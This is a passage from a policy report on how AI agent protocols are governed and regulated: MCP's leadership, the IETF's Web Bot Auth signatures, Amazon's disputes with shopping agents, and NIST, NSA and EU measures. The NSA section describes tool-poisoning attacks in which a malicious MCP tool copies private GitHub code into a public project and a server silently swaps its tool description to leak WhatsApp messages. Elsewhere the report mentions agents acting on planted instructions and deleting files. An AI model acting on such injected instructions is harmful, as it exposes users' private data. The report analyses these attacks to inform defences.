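Bucknall and colleagues worry that the leaders could use this power to favour their employers' products, block features that help competitors, or refuse to adopt a security measure that their employers dislike, though they do not accuse anyone of doing so. They also acknowledge that concentrated power might make MCP safer if the leaders used it to push through protections that developers would rather avoid.

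MCP's record gives some support to both sides. The maintainers replaced the weak client registration method within months, which a larger committee might not have managed. But when OX Security asked for a safer way to start local servers, Anthropic refused, and nobody outside the company could require it to reconsider. Judged by output, the first decision was good and the second is debatable. The second is clearly worse on throughput, whoever was right about the technology, because the affected companies had no part in making it.

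Schmidt argues that a bad process can undermine trust even in good results, so process can matter even to someone whose agent has just deleted their files. MCP's process also matters for a more practical reason. Outsiders often can't tell whether a security decision was good until years later, when it may be very hard to reverse.

### Testing the defences

Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, seats belong to individuals, and no company has a reserved place. Maintainers are supposed to put the project ahead of their employers. They have also written safeguards against "organizational capture" into the rules on roles. A new member needs sponsors from two different organisations, and a core maintainer who settles a dispute within a group may not share an employer with either side.

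These safeguards are weakest for the most powerful roles. A single core maintainer can sponsor a new member instead of the two organisations, and no rule limits how many core maintainers or leads may come from one company. Individual seats do have advantages, since an engineer who changes jobs keeps the seat and the former employer can't simply send a replacement. But an engineer's employer still pays their salary and decides how much time they can spend on MCP. The IETF also treats participants as individuals, and critics there still complain of corporate capture.

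Only the early stages of proposing a change to the Model Context Protocol are open to anyone. *Contributing to MCP* says that anybody may attend and speak at group meetings, comment on proposals or report a problem, which is more access than most companies give outsiders. To get any further, an outsider now needs a working group's sponsorship and then the core maintainers' approval. Earlier in the year, the protocol's roadmap included a plan to let trusted working groups accept some proposals without a full review by the core maintainers. The current guidelines let working groups sponsor proposals but not accept them.

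Some filtering is unavoidable in a project this popular, and a working group can improve a weak proposal before it reaches a vote. Outsiders can also succeed without climbing the hierarchy if a maintainer takes up their idea, but they can't propose changes to the governance rules. Pineda (2026) admits in *A Stronger Voice*, published on the foundation's own website, that the way from wanting to contribute to actually doing so also "stayed foggy" for many of the foundation's paying members.

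A better argument for small groups is that they keep the design coherent as a project grows, which is why MCP's maintainers keep their core group small. Committees tend to settle disagreements by including everyone's favourite feature, and each extra feature gives developers more to build and attackers more to exploit. The decision to drop sampling, which few clients supported, suggests that MCP's small group can also remove features.

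This is a good reason to limit the group to eight decision-makers, but not to let two of them serve for life. A small group could serve fixed terms, or let a large majority of its members remove a leader, as PyTorch does, and still produce a coherent design. Stability during rapid growth is a reason to avoid frequent elections, but that reason will weaken as the protocol matures, and by then only the two leads will be able to propose a change.

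TCP/IP's defeat of OSI seems at first to favour the current arrangement. OSI's committees tried to write complete standards before anyone had built working versions. They had to reconcile the interests of many national delegations, which made the standards so complex that different companies' products often couldn't work together. The engineers behind TCP/IP tested each idea in running software and revised it. One part of OSI survived, though. Its X.509 format for digital certificates is still used to secure much of the internet.

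But TCP/IP did not win because a few people controlled it. The IETF took over development of the internet's protocols in 1986 and within two years was open to anyone interested. In 1992 David Clark, one of the internet's leading engineers, summed up its culture as "We reject: kings, presidents and voting." MCP, by contrast, has two benevolent dictators and an eight-person vote. TCP/IP also had more official help than is usually acknowledged. The US Department of Defense paid for its development and switched off the older protocol on the department's own network, ARPANET, on 1 January 1983. OSI's failure strongly supports MCP's rule that every proposal needs a working prototype, but it has little bearing on whether leaders should be removable, because the protocol that won came from the more open organisation.

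Finally, anyone who dislikes how MCP is run can copy it and develop their own version, because the specification and code are under the Apache 2.0 licence. Open-source projects have long relied on the threat of such a copy, called a fork, to keep leaders reasonable. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that this would work for MCP, because a new protocol would start with no servers or hosts, and most of the companies that could afford to back it already support MCP through the foundation. They add that a fork only helps people who write protocols, while many others have an interest in how MCP is run.

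The threat is probably more credible coming from a few companies. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all make hosts with huge numbers of users, and if two of them agreed on a different version, many server developers would follow. MCP's leaders therefore have good reason to listen to them. A small developer can't make that threat, and a person who uses an AI application doesn't choose its protocol.

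## The Internet Engineering Task Force: may a website identify and refuse an agent?

On 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, from its online store. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. One of Amazon's objections is that Muse doesn't identify itself while it browses. A program that connects through MCP or A2A is obviously software, but Muse opens the same pages as a human customer, and a website can't reliably tell the two apart.

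The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is working on a standard, Web Bot Auth, that would let such agents sign their requests. The IETF sells no seats and has no lifetime leaders, so the work also shows how an organisation more open than the Agentic AI Foundation handles a conflict between large companies.

### How an agent signs a request

Websites now recognise automated visitors mainly by two weak signals, the User-Agent header and the IP address. The header is a name that the visiting software gives itself and that anyone can copy, and the address often belongs to a cloud company that rents it out. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes adding a digital signature, based on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a general IETF standard from 2024 for signing chosen parts of a web message.

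Suppose an agent run by agent.example opens a product page at shop.example:

1. In advance, agent.example creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed address on its website.
2. The agent's software signs parts of the request with the private key. These include the shop's hostname, the address of agent.example, and the times at which the signature starts and expires.
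3. The shop reads the address of agent.example from the request, fetches the key file or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
4. The shop decides under its own policy whether to serve the agent, slow it down or refuse it.

Simplified, the signed request looks like this:

```http
GET /kettles/42 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
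                 created=1790000000; expires=1790000300;
                 keyid="(fingerprint of the public key)";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=(the signature)
```

The entry `@authority` stands for the shop's hostname. The shop and the agent's maker don't need any earlier contact, which is the main advantage over giving every agent a password for every site. A shop can also refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, so the agent may get in if it tries again with one.

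### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published by agent.example signed the request. Meunier and Major warn that it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. If the shop already knows which company owns agent.example, it can conclude that the company vouches for the key. Otherwise it can only recognise a repeat visitor that uses the same key.

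The signature doesn't identify the customer either. The protocol does not authenticate people or define delegation, which other IETF drafts on delegated authority cover.

A signature also may not cover what the agent is doing. The one in the example covers the shop's hostname but not the page, so it is valid for any request to that shop until it expires. Someone could copy it from a request to view a kettle and attach it to an order for one, though they would still need the customer's login. Under the draft, agents SHOULD also sign the type of request and the page, and the draft recommends an expiry time of at most 24 hours. The signature still doesn't cover the contents of an order unless the agent adds a fingerprint of them. Meunier and Major left that optional because most automated visitors only read pages. That makes sense for search crawlers, but a shop that takes orders from agents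 should probably require the fingerprint.

A bigger limitation is that an agent can stop signing its requests. If shop.example blocks agent.example, the agent's maker can register another domain or send unsigned requests that look like an ordinary browser's. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. It therefore works well for a site that admits only known agents, but poorly for one that wants to admit everyone except a few. Agent makers also have a reason to sign only where sites treat signed requests better than unsigned ones. If Muse had signed its requests, for example, Amazon could have blocked it with a single rule.

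### Disputes in the working group

The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page covers websites meant mainly for people. It includes search crawlers, web archivers, AI training crawlers and agents acting for end users. The group may not work on authenticating end users, rating the reputation of bots or defining a vocabulary for what bots intend to do. It also may not work on detecting bots that don't take part, which a site in Amazon's position would most want.

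Participants first disagreed about whether to include AI agents. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, the original request for a group, left out most "agentic" uses as too uncertain and complex. At a meeting in Madrid in July 2025, some participants worried about the scope and whether the work was achievable. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Authentication* record, a two-hour side meeting there led to "several changes and expansions" in the proposed charter. The version the steering group approved in October 2025 includes agents.

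A second concern was that the design could create gatekeepers. The IETF's *DRAFT Charter* prohibited the design from introducing any new "choke points" around the identity of software other than browsers. The approved charter is less strict: the group should consider the burden on bots and websites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks", and is to produce a document that addresses effects on the openness of the web.

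The fear behind the original wording is reasonable. A site can have a proxy, a service that receives its traffic first, check signatures for it. Cloudflare, Meunier's employer, runs such a service and says it handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. Its default settings could determine which agents get into millions of sites whose owners have never considered the matter. Shops in Visa's payment scheme already recognise approved agents by their signed requests.

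One advantage of the draft is that it needs no central authority. Anyone with a domain can publish a key, so a student with a home-made agent can sign requests just as Google can. But the signature won't help the student if sites admit only agents from a short list of familiar companies. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose a standard card on which an agent states its identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. These cards would let an unknown agent describe itself to sites, but they would also make it easier for a large intermediary to compile such a list.

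The third dispute is about whether an agent should have to name itself. The IETF (2026) agenda for a July session gave 40 minutes each to two drafts, Meunier's and *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, by the security engineer Eric Rescorla. Meunier and Major's protocol offers no anonymity, and they say agents that need it should use something else. They also warn that a key belonging to one person lets sites track that person. Somebody who runs an agent on their own laptop would have to choose between being trackable, sharing a company's key and not signing. Cryptographers have ways to prove that a visitor holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is, but somebody has to issue the credentials, and the issuer could become a choke point too.

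The working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026, according to the history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Adoption makes it the group's official starting point, but participants can still change any part of it. The charter had called for a finished specification in April.

Another IETF group, WIMSE, uses the same signatures to let one service prove to another which program is calling it. WIMSE works on identity for software running across several clouds or companies, and Sheffer (2026) announced a new version of its draft on these signatures. Web Bot Auth won't settle how A2A agents identify themselves to one another, because its charter excludes interfaces between agents.

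### The same conflict in court

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, began a year before the block on Muse. In August 2025 Amazon noticed that Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent, was shopping in its store. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter of 31 October that Comet posed as Google Chrome and that Perplexity had refused to make its agent act transparently. It sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Amazon argued the "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick", while Perplexity called Amazon's threats "bullying". According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity also said Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermines its advertising and upselling.

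Rescorla, on his blog Educated Guesswork, separates three complaints in the suit: security flaws in Comet could harm its users, Comet's users miss Amazon's personalised shopping, and Comet identifies itself as Chrome. Web Bot Auth could solve only the last, because a signed agent can be just as insecure as an unsigned one and just as bad for Amazon's advertising. An agent built on Chrome's open-source code has a practical reason to give Chrome's name, since some pages otherwise display badly. A separate signature could let it keep using that name and still identify itself.

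On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Comet's agent from the store while the case continued. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company kept accessing Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, paused her order a week later and threw it out on 4 August.

The appeals judges held that the customer, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers when Comet shops there. They considered the assistant "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against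 Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place.

This is close to agent makers' argument that a site should treat a user's agent as the user. However, the judges limited their holding to the meaning of "access" in the hacking law and to the facts before them, and they did not give agents a right to enter websites. In a footnote, they also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service for users, which Amazon has since done. The notice that Muse's users now see cites the Conditions of Use that Amazon's customers have accepted. Amazon's amended complaint against Perplexity, filed on 21 September, also relies on contract law.

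The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. That could matter because the ruling depends on the user being the one who acts. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at how each provider helps its users. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. The facts are unclear, but Goldman's reading is that RMG supplied ticket-buying software that brokers operated themselves. Perplexity could similarly defeat the hacking claim but lose on another.

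Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly convincing. A delivery app runs its own marketplace, whereas Muse buys from Amazon as a human assistant might, for a customer who already has an account there. But a human assistant doesn't serve millions of customers at once. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, while Meta says the agent can use them without seeing them. If Amazon is right, one break-in at Meta could expose many accounts.

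The ruling shifts some of the risk to customers. If the customer is the one who accesses the store, the customer is also the one who breaks its terms, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Suing customers over routine purchases would be terrible publicity, so closing their accounts seems a more realistic threat. Either way, the risk would fall on customers who may never have read the terms, although Meta and Perplexity certainly have.

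### How the IETF makes decisions

The IETF doesn't govern websites, so nobody can appeal to it about being blocked by Amazon. People can influence the standard, however, because the IETF has no formal membership and anyone may join a working group's mailing list and object to a draft.

Groups decide by rough consensus. The chairs judge whether the group has dealt with each objection, often after asking people in the room to hum for or against. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014), Pete Resnick explains that five people in favour and a hundred against might still be rough consensus, if the group has properly answered the hundred's objections. So a company gains little by filling a room with employees, but the outcome depends heavily on the chairs, who decide when an answer is good enough. The steering group, which oversees all the IETF's technical work, must then approve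 the finished draft.

A nominating committee appoints the steering group and most other senior leaders. Its ten voting members are drawn at random from qualified volunteers, such as people who attended three of the last five meetings, and no more than two may have the same employer. Leaders mostly serve two-year terms. Bucknall and colleagues add that 20 eligible participants can petition to recall a leader, and a similarly drawn committee can then remove that leader by a three-quarters majority.

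Participants can also appeal individual decisions. Under RFC 2026, which Scott Bradner edited in 1996, someone who believes that a group ignored their view, or made a technical choice that endangers its work, can complain to the chairs, then to the responsible area director, the steering group and finally the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), the IETF's senior technical body. They must start the appeal within two months of the decision. The student with the home-made agent could use this route if the Web Bot Auth chairs dismissed an objection about choke points. OX Security had no comparable way to appeal when Anthropic declined to change how MCP starts local servers.

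The people who hear these appeals come from the same community as those who made the decision, so an outsider may doubt their independence. But they have to answer, and the IETF publishes both the appeals and the responses.

### Duties to security and to end users

Every IETF specification must include a section on security considerations. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (RFC 3552), which Rescorla and Brian Korver wrote in 2003, requires authors to describe which attacks they considered, which ones the protocol prevents, which ones it doesn't, and why they left any out of scope.

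Meunier and Major's draft states that it provides no way to revoke a stolen key. The owner can remove the key from the published file, but each site will keep accepting the key until it refreshes its saved copy of the file. The draft also warns that a site that fetches key files on request could be tricked into contacting machines inside its own network.

But RFC 3552 has a gap where agents are concerned. Rescorla and Korver generally assume that attackers control the network but not the computers at each end, because protecting a protocol from a compromised participant is extremely difficult. An agent that has read planted instructions is a compromised participant. It will sign a harmful request correctly, and the shop will see a valid signature from a reputable company. None of the eleven topics in the draft's security section covers this. Meunier and Major do say elsewhere that a signature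 doesn't show that an agent is benign, but shops will probably still treat signed agents as safer. An explicit warning in the security section would take only a paragraph.

*The Internet is for End Users* (RFC 8890), which Mark Nottingham wrote for the IAB in 2020, argues that IETF decisions should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. Nottingham uses the web browser as an example of software that stands between users and websites and protects the users. Agent makers can fairly say that an agent has the same role, and that a standard which helps sites refuse agents favours the sites.

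Amazon could also cite RFC 8890, since its customers are end users too and it says it is protecting their credentials. The readers of a small news site are also end users, and they suffer if bots overload it. The guidance is more useful for details, such as not requiring a key that identifies one person, than for deciding who should win the conflict. It represents the IAB's view and is not binding, so a working group could ignore it without breaking any rule.

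### How open the process is in practice

Many IETF participants contribute on company time. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. Cloudflare and Amazon employees wrote the proposed agent card, so Amazon staff are helping to design a voluntary way for agents to identify themselves while Amazon's lawyers try to compel agents to do so. These engineers know the problem well, and a standard that Cloudflare and Google ignored would achieve little. But their employers would also benefit from particular outcomes, and nobody pays engineers to represent customers whose agents are turned away by shops.

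Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts from 2010 to 2019. That is three to four times an equal share but not a monopoly, and one would expect experienced engineers to write more. Authors also don't control what happens to a draft, which can fail if others object. But Web Bot Auth suggests that a few people can have wide influence. Rescorla wrote the rival draft and co-wrote the guidance on security considerations. Nottingham wrote both the guidance on end users and a draft listing the uses that Web Bot Auth should serve.

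Critics also point to cultural barriers, and Bucknall and colleagues mention research on "confrontational working practices" that shut out non-profit organisations. Time is probably a barrier too. The EFF supported Perplexity in the appeals court with one document, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed another. Each organisation would need someone able to argue about headers and keys on a mailing list for a year or more to have a similar say on Web Bot Auth.

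The IETF is nonetheless much more open than MCP's leadership, though slower. MCP's maintainers took under five months to turn a proposal into a new method of client registration, while the Web Bot Auth group took more than ten months just to adopt a first draft. Companies didn't wait for the group, and Meunier and Major had to let sites accept an older form of the Signature-Agent header because software already in use still sends it. If enough large sites and agent makers settle on what they have now, the working group may be able to document their choices but no longer change them.

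## What governments have done about agent standards

No government has a vote on what MCP or A2A requires. Public bodies can join the Agentic AI Foundation only as associates, and at the IETF a civil servant is one participant among many. But unlike standards bodies, governments can set conditions for what they buy, publish warnings that companies take seriously, and pass laws. The United States has mostly organised discussions and issued warnings. The European Union has a law under which technical standards count as evidence of compliance, but its lawmakers didn't have agent protocols in mind.

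### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US federal agency that writes technical guidance and has no power to fine AI companies. It launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describe three parts:

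- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines. It also works to keep the US in a leading position in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** NIST looks for barriers that stop agents from working together. The National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects, including agent protocols.
- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security tests that could inform protocol designers and help consumers compare products.

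The plan was therefore to help companies write the rules. NIST's stated aims include public trust in agents and US "dominance at the technological frontier".

Twelve days earlier, NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked many of the questions that A2A leaves open. They asked how a company can give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, how an agent can prove that it may take a specific action, and how a log can tie that action to the human who authorised it. In the checkout example, answers to these questions would supply most of what went missing between the engineer and the restart of `payments-api`.

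The concept paper proposes a laboratory demonstration using commercial products, followed by a practice guide. MCP and OAuth come first on its list of candidate standards. A2A isn't on the list, although delegation is one of the project's areas of interest. Booth and colleagues also limit the first phase to agents inside a company and exclude outside agents from untrusted sources. This is a sensible start because a company can control its own agents, but the first phase leaves out Amazon's dispute with Perplexity and the traveller whose agent buys the wrong ticket.

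### Who responded

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper received over 600 formal responses "from across industry". In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted over 80 substantive comments on a separate NIST request for information about agent security. The two figures don't show which consultation attracted more interest, because the first includes every formal response and the second only substantive comments.

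Many respondents had both expertise and a commercial interest. SpruceID, which submitted *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), builds digital identity wallets. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, answered the security request. So did two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, whose comments the Center for Cybersecurity Policy published. In that request, NIST had invited input from agent developers, deployers and security researchers, "among others". Anyone could respond, but few people who have lost money because of an agent's mistake are likely to answer a consultation on token formats.

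*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption. The commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information, and promote standards. All three would burden companies less than binding rules would.

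### What NIST has published since

The most informative result so far is NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future*, written by two of the concept paper's authors. They draw on the public comments to list common bad habits, such as giving an agent one's own password or a key that never expires. They are sceptical of relying on human approval. They compare it to attacks in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person taps "allow", and warn that agents that ask too many questions will train users to do the same. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused fewer dangerous commands the longer they worked, which supports this warning.

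The paper acknowledges that standards may not yet exist for this problem, but it understates one that does. It says MCP "warns against" using elicitation to collect sensitive information, whereas the protocol forbids servers to request passwords through an ordinary form.

In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens, which it wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) explains that the guidelines are for federal agencies and cloud providers and cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. They aren't specific to agents, but they apply to agents' tokens too. A second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

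Other work has moved more slowly. NIST maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems, and is preparing "overlays" that adapt it to particular kinds of AI. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the overlays for single agents and groups of agents as proposals. The identity demonstration was still "planned" when Galluzzo spoke about it on 10 November. In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified way to identify AI agents across agencies (PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026)).

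The overlays use "super intelligence" in their title because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence". The White House announced an accord with industry on the same day, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that under the plan, industry leaders may be allowed to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

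Self-regulatory bodies can have enforcement powers. FINRA, the private body that polices US stockbrokers, can fine or expel its members, but a federal regulator supervises it and approves its rules. Without a similar supervisor, a new organisation for AI would be more like the Agentic AI Foundation.

The first joint guidance after the order was also voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends ten practices, including keeping evidence and notifying the government, for cases where an agent breaks its operator's limits without being told to. It is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, so it has little bearing on how ordinary agents connect to tools.

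### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

A private company can ignore all of this guidance without breaking the law, but NIST documents have become obligations in other ways in the past.

Federal agencies are affected first because they must meet NIST's security standards and, under White House budget policy, much of NIST's guidance. If NIST finishes the agent overlays, agencies that deploy agents will be expected to apply the overlays and will probably require their suppliers to do the same.

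Procurement can go further by making guidance enforceable. Since the end of 2017, US defence contracts have required companies that handle sensitive unclassified information to apply the controls in another NIST document, SP 800-171, which NIST wrote as guidance. The contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110 for its compliance, but an outside consultant later put the score at minus 142. In 2025 the company paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

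A government buyer could do the same with MCP. A contract for an AI assistant could require that users can deny any tool call and that the software records who or what approved each one. MCP's SHOULD would then become a requirement for that supplier, without the approval of the protocol's maintainers. The supplier might well ship the same feature to everyone else, since maintaining two versions is expensive. But the clause wouldn't bind companies that don't sell to the government. The federal rule on HTTPS had the same limitation.

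Courts are the slowest route. In a US negligence case, a judge or jury can consider recognised guidance when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, but whether the company followed it rarely settles the matter. Some states have gone further by statute. Ohio, for example, gives a business a defence against certain data-breach claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, including NIST's. A company sued over a runaway agent will find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, because NIST has publicly described it.

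### The NSA's criticism of MCP

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies abroad and helps protect US military and intelligence systems, was much blunter. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May, describes the protocol's design as "flexible and underspecified" and concludes that the protocol's security depends on careful implementation rather than on built-in guarantees. The guidance is not binding, even on defence contractors.

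The NSA distinguishes gaps in the specification from mistakes by developers, although the two often overlap. The table compares the agency's main complaints with the MCP release of 28 July 2026.

| Weakness | Cause, according to the NSA | NSA's recommendation | Did the July version fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Login is optional in the protocol, and many developers omit it | Separate trust zones, minimal access, sandboxes | Partly: stricter login checks, but login is still optional |
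| Long-lived or stolen tokens | The protocol sets no full token lifecycle | Time limits tied to each request | Partly: tighter rules on where credentials may go |
| Altered or repeated messages | The protocol can't verify message integrity | Signatures, expiry times, protection against replay | No |
| Weak approval | The protocol can't enforce consent, and some products can't record it | None specific to approval | No: still a SHOULD |
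| Silent changes to approved servers | Servers can often change without a new approval | Code audits, an inventory of versions | No |
| Missing logs | The protocol leaves audit rules to developers, and many log little | Record every call, its inputs and the identities involved | No: still a SHOULD |
| Unchecked inputs | Mostly developers | Check inputs against a schema and the context | Servers already had to validate them |

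Two incidents that the NSA describes show why approval belongs on the list, because in both the user had approved something but not what happened. In one, users of GitHub's MCP server gave it access to all their code projects at once, so a malicious tool could read a private project and publish its contents in a public one. In the other, researchers connected a hostile server to an assistant that was also connected to WhatsApp. The server showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use, and the assistant then leaked the user's messages.

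Surprisingly, then, the NSA names poor approval as a weakness but makes no recommendation specifically about it. Perhaps it has as little faith in prompts as NIST does. The narrower permissions it does recommend would have kept the GitHub tool away from private projects, and the filter it recommends on outgoing traffic might have stopped the WhatsApp leak. But an organisation that followed every recommendation could still have no rule on which actions need a person's agreement, or on what happens when a server changes after approval. MCP's own security group hasn't settled the second question either.

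The recommendation on message integrity is hard to follow when messages pass between companies. MCP relies on encrypting the connection, which protects a message between machines but not from a compromised program along the way. The NSA points out that developers can also sign each message. This works inside one organisation, where the same team controls both ends. But a host from one company can't check a signature from another company's server unless both use the same format, and only the protocol's maintainers are in a good position to define one. The July version requires clients to include more information in each request, but not a signature or an expiry time. It does define an error for headers that don't match the message, but an attacker who can rewrite both will pass that check.

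The NSA overstates its case when it writes that the core specification sets no requirements for managing a token's lifecycle. The November 2025 version already required authorization servers to replace refresh tokens, the long-lived credentials used to obtain new access tokens, for applications that can't store a secret securely. But it only recommended short lifetimes for access tokens, so the NSA's broader complaint stands.

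The July release did more to address another of the NSA's concerns, that MCP lets servers send requests to clients, reversing the usual pattern. Sampling is the clearest example, and the maintainers are phasing it out. Van Gent proposed dropping it in April, a month before the NSA's guidance appeared, so the guidance can't be credited with that change. The maintainers also had only two months after the guidance to redesign a protocol that was already close to release. The version due in March 2027 will be a fairer test of whether they took the guidance into account.

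### How the EU turns a standard into legal evidence

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Under Article 14, for example, the people who oversee such a system must be able to override its output and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. The technical detail comes from harmonised standards, in roughly these steps:

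1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write a standard that covers the requirement.
2. A committee of experts, many of them from companies, drafts the text. The national bodies comment and vote on it.
3. The Commission checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.
4. From then on, regulators must presume that a company which follows the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

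The company can choose another method, but it must itself show that the method satisfies the law. Few companies will take that risk if a standard is available. This gives a committee's text much of the force of legislation in practice, and the EU's highest court has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. If the committee fails or is too slow, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same effect.

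The committee for AI is called JTC 21. In 2023 the Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, and set a deadline of April 2025. JTC 21 missed it, and did not put any draft standard for the Act out for public consultation until October 2025, when it released one on quality management. CEN and CENELEC then shortened their procedures, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

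EU legislators have since postponed the duties. Systems in listed fields such as recruitment, education and credit must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The ten subjects don't include agent protocols or delegation between agents, which isn't surprising, as the Commission made its request about eighteen months before Anthropic released MCP. The draft most likely to affect tool calls is prEN 18229-1, which deals with logging, transparency and human oversight. But it covers oversight of a high-risk system as a whole, so developers will probably have to work out how it applies to a single call.

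Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants and fetches their files through MCP. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, so if the agent's host gives nobody a way to stop it, the product can conform to MCP and still break Article 14. Oversight only has to suit the risk and the system's autonomy, so the Act doesn't require a person to approve every tool call. It does call for overseers to be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily, which no agent protocol does. The company must also build in automatic logs, which MCP only recommends.

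If the recruitment agent passes work to another firm's agent through A2A, the Act relies on contracts. The company that sells a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components, setting out the information and technical access the company needs to comply. But this duty doesn't cover most tools that suppliers give away under an open-source licence, and many MCP servers are distributed this way.

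Most of the agents in the earlier cases aren't high-risk, so these rules normally don't cover a shopping agent that buys a flight for the wrong day or a coding agent that deletes a folder. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may matter more for them. From December 2027 it will require commercial software to be secure by default and able to record security-related activity. A company that sells a product built on MCP's kits could then have to fix an unsafe way of starting local servers, regardless of Anthropic's view of the design. Organisations that support open-source software, possibly including the Linux Foundation, will have lighter duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with regulators.

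### International bodies and China

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members include governments. Its standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) counts the ITU's standards arm and ISO among the many bodies working on different parts of AI. The ITU's clearest contribution to agents is X.509, an old standard for certificates that survived from OSI. NIST lists it among the foundations on which agent identity can build.

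ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Outside auditors can certify companies against it, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate covers a company's procedures, so a buyer can't learn from it whether a particular host lets users refuse a tool call. ISO and IEC could also adopt an agent protocol developed elsewhere, as they did in 2021 with SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for listing software components. National standards bodies would then vote on MCP or A2A, but companies would already have finished most of the text.

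China makes less of a distinction between standards and rules. Under Chinese law, national standards can be recommended or mandatory, and the government can use mandatory ones to fill in the details of a regulation. When it required labels on AI-generated content from September 2025, a mandatory standard specified how to apply them. Large Chinese companies have also turned to foreign protocols to connect agents. Huawei and Tencent both use A2A, which is widely used but has no Chinese member on its steering committee. Their use of it gives Beijing a reason to want a domestic protocol.

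### Participant, critic and lawmaker

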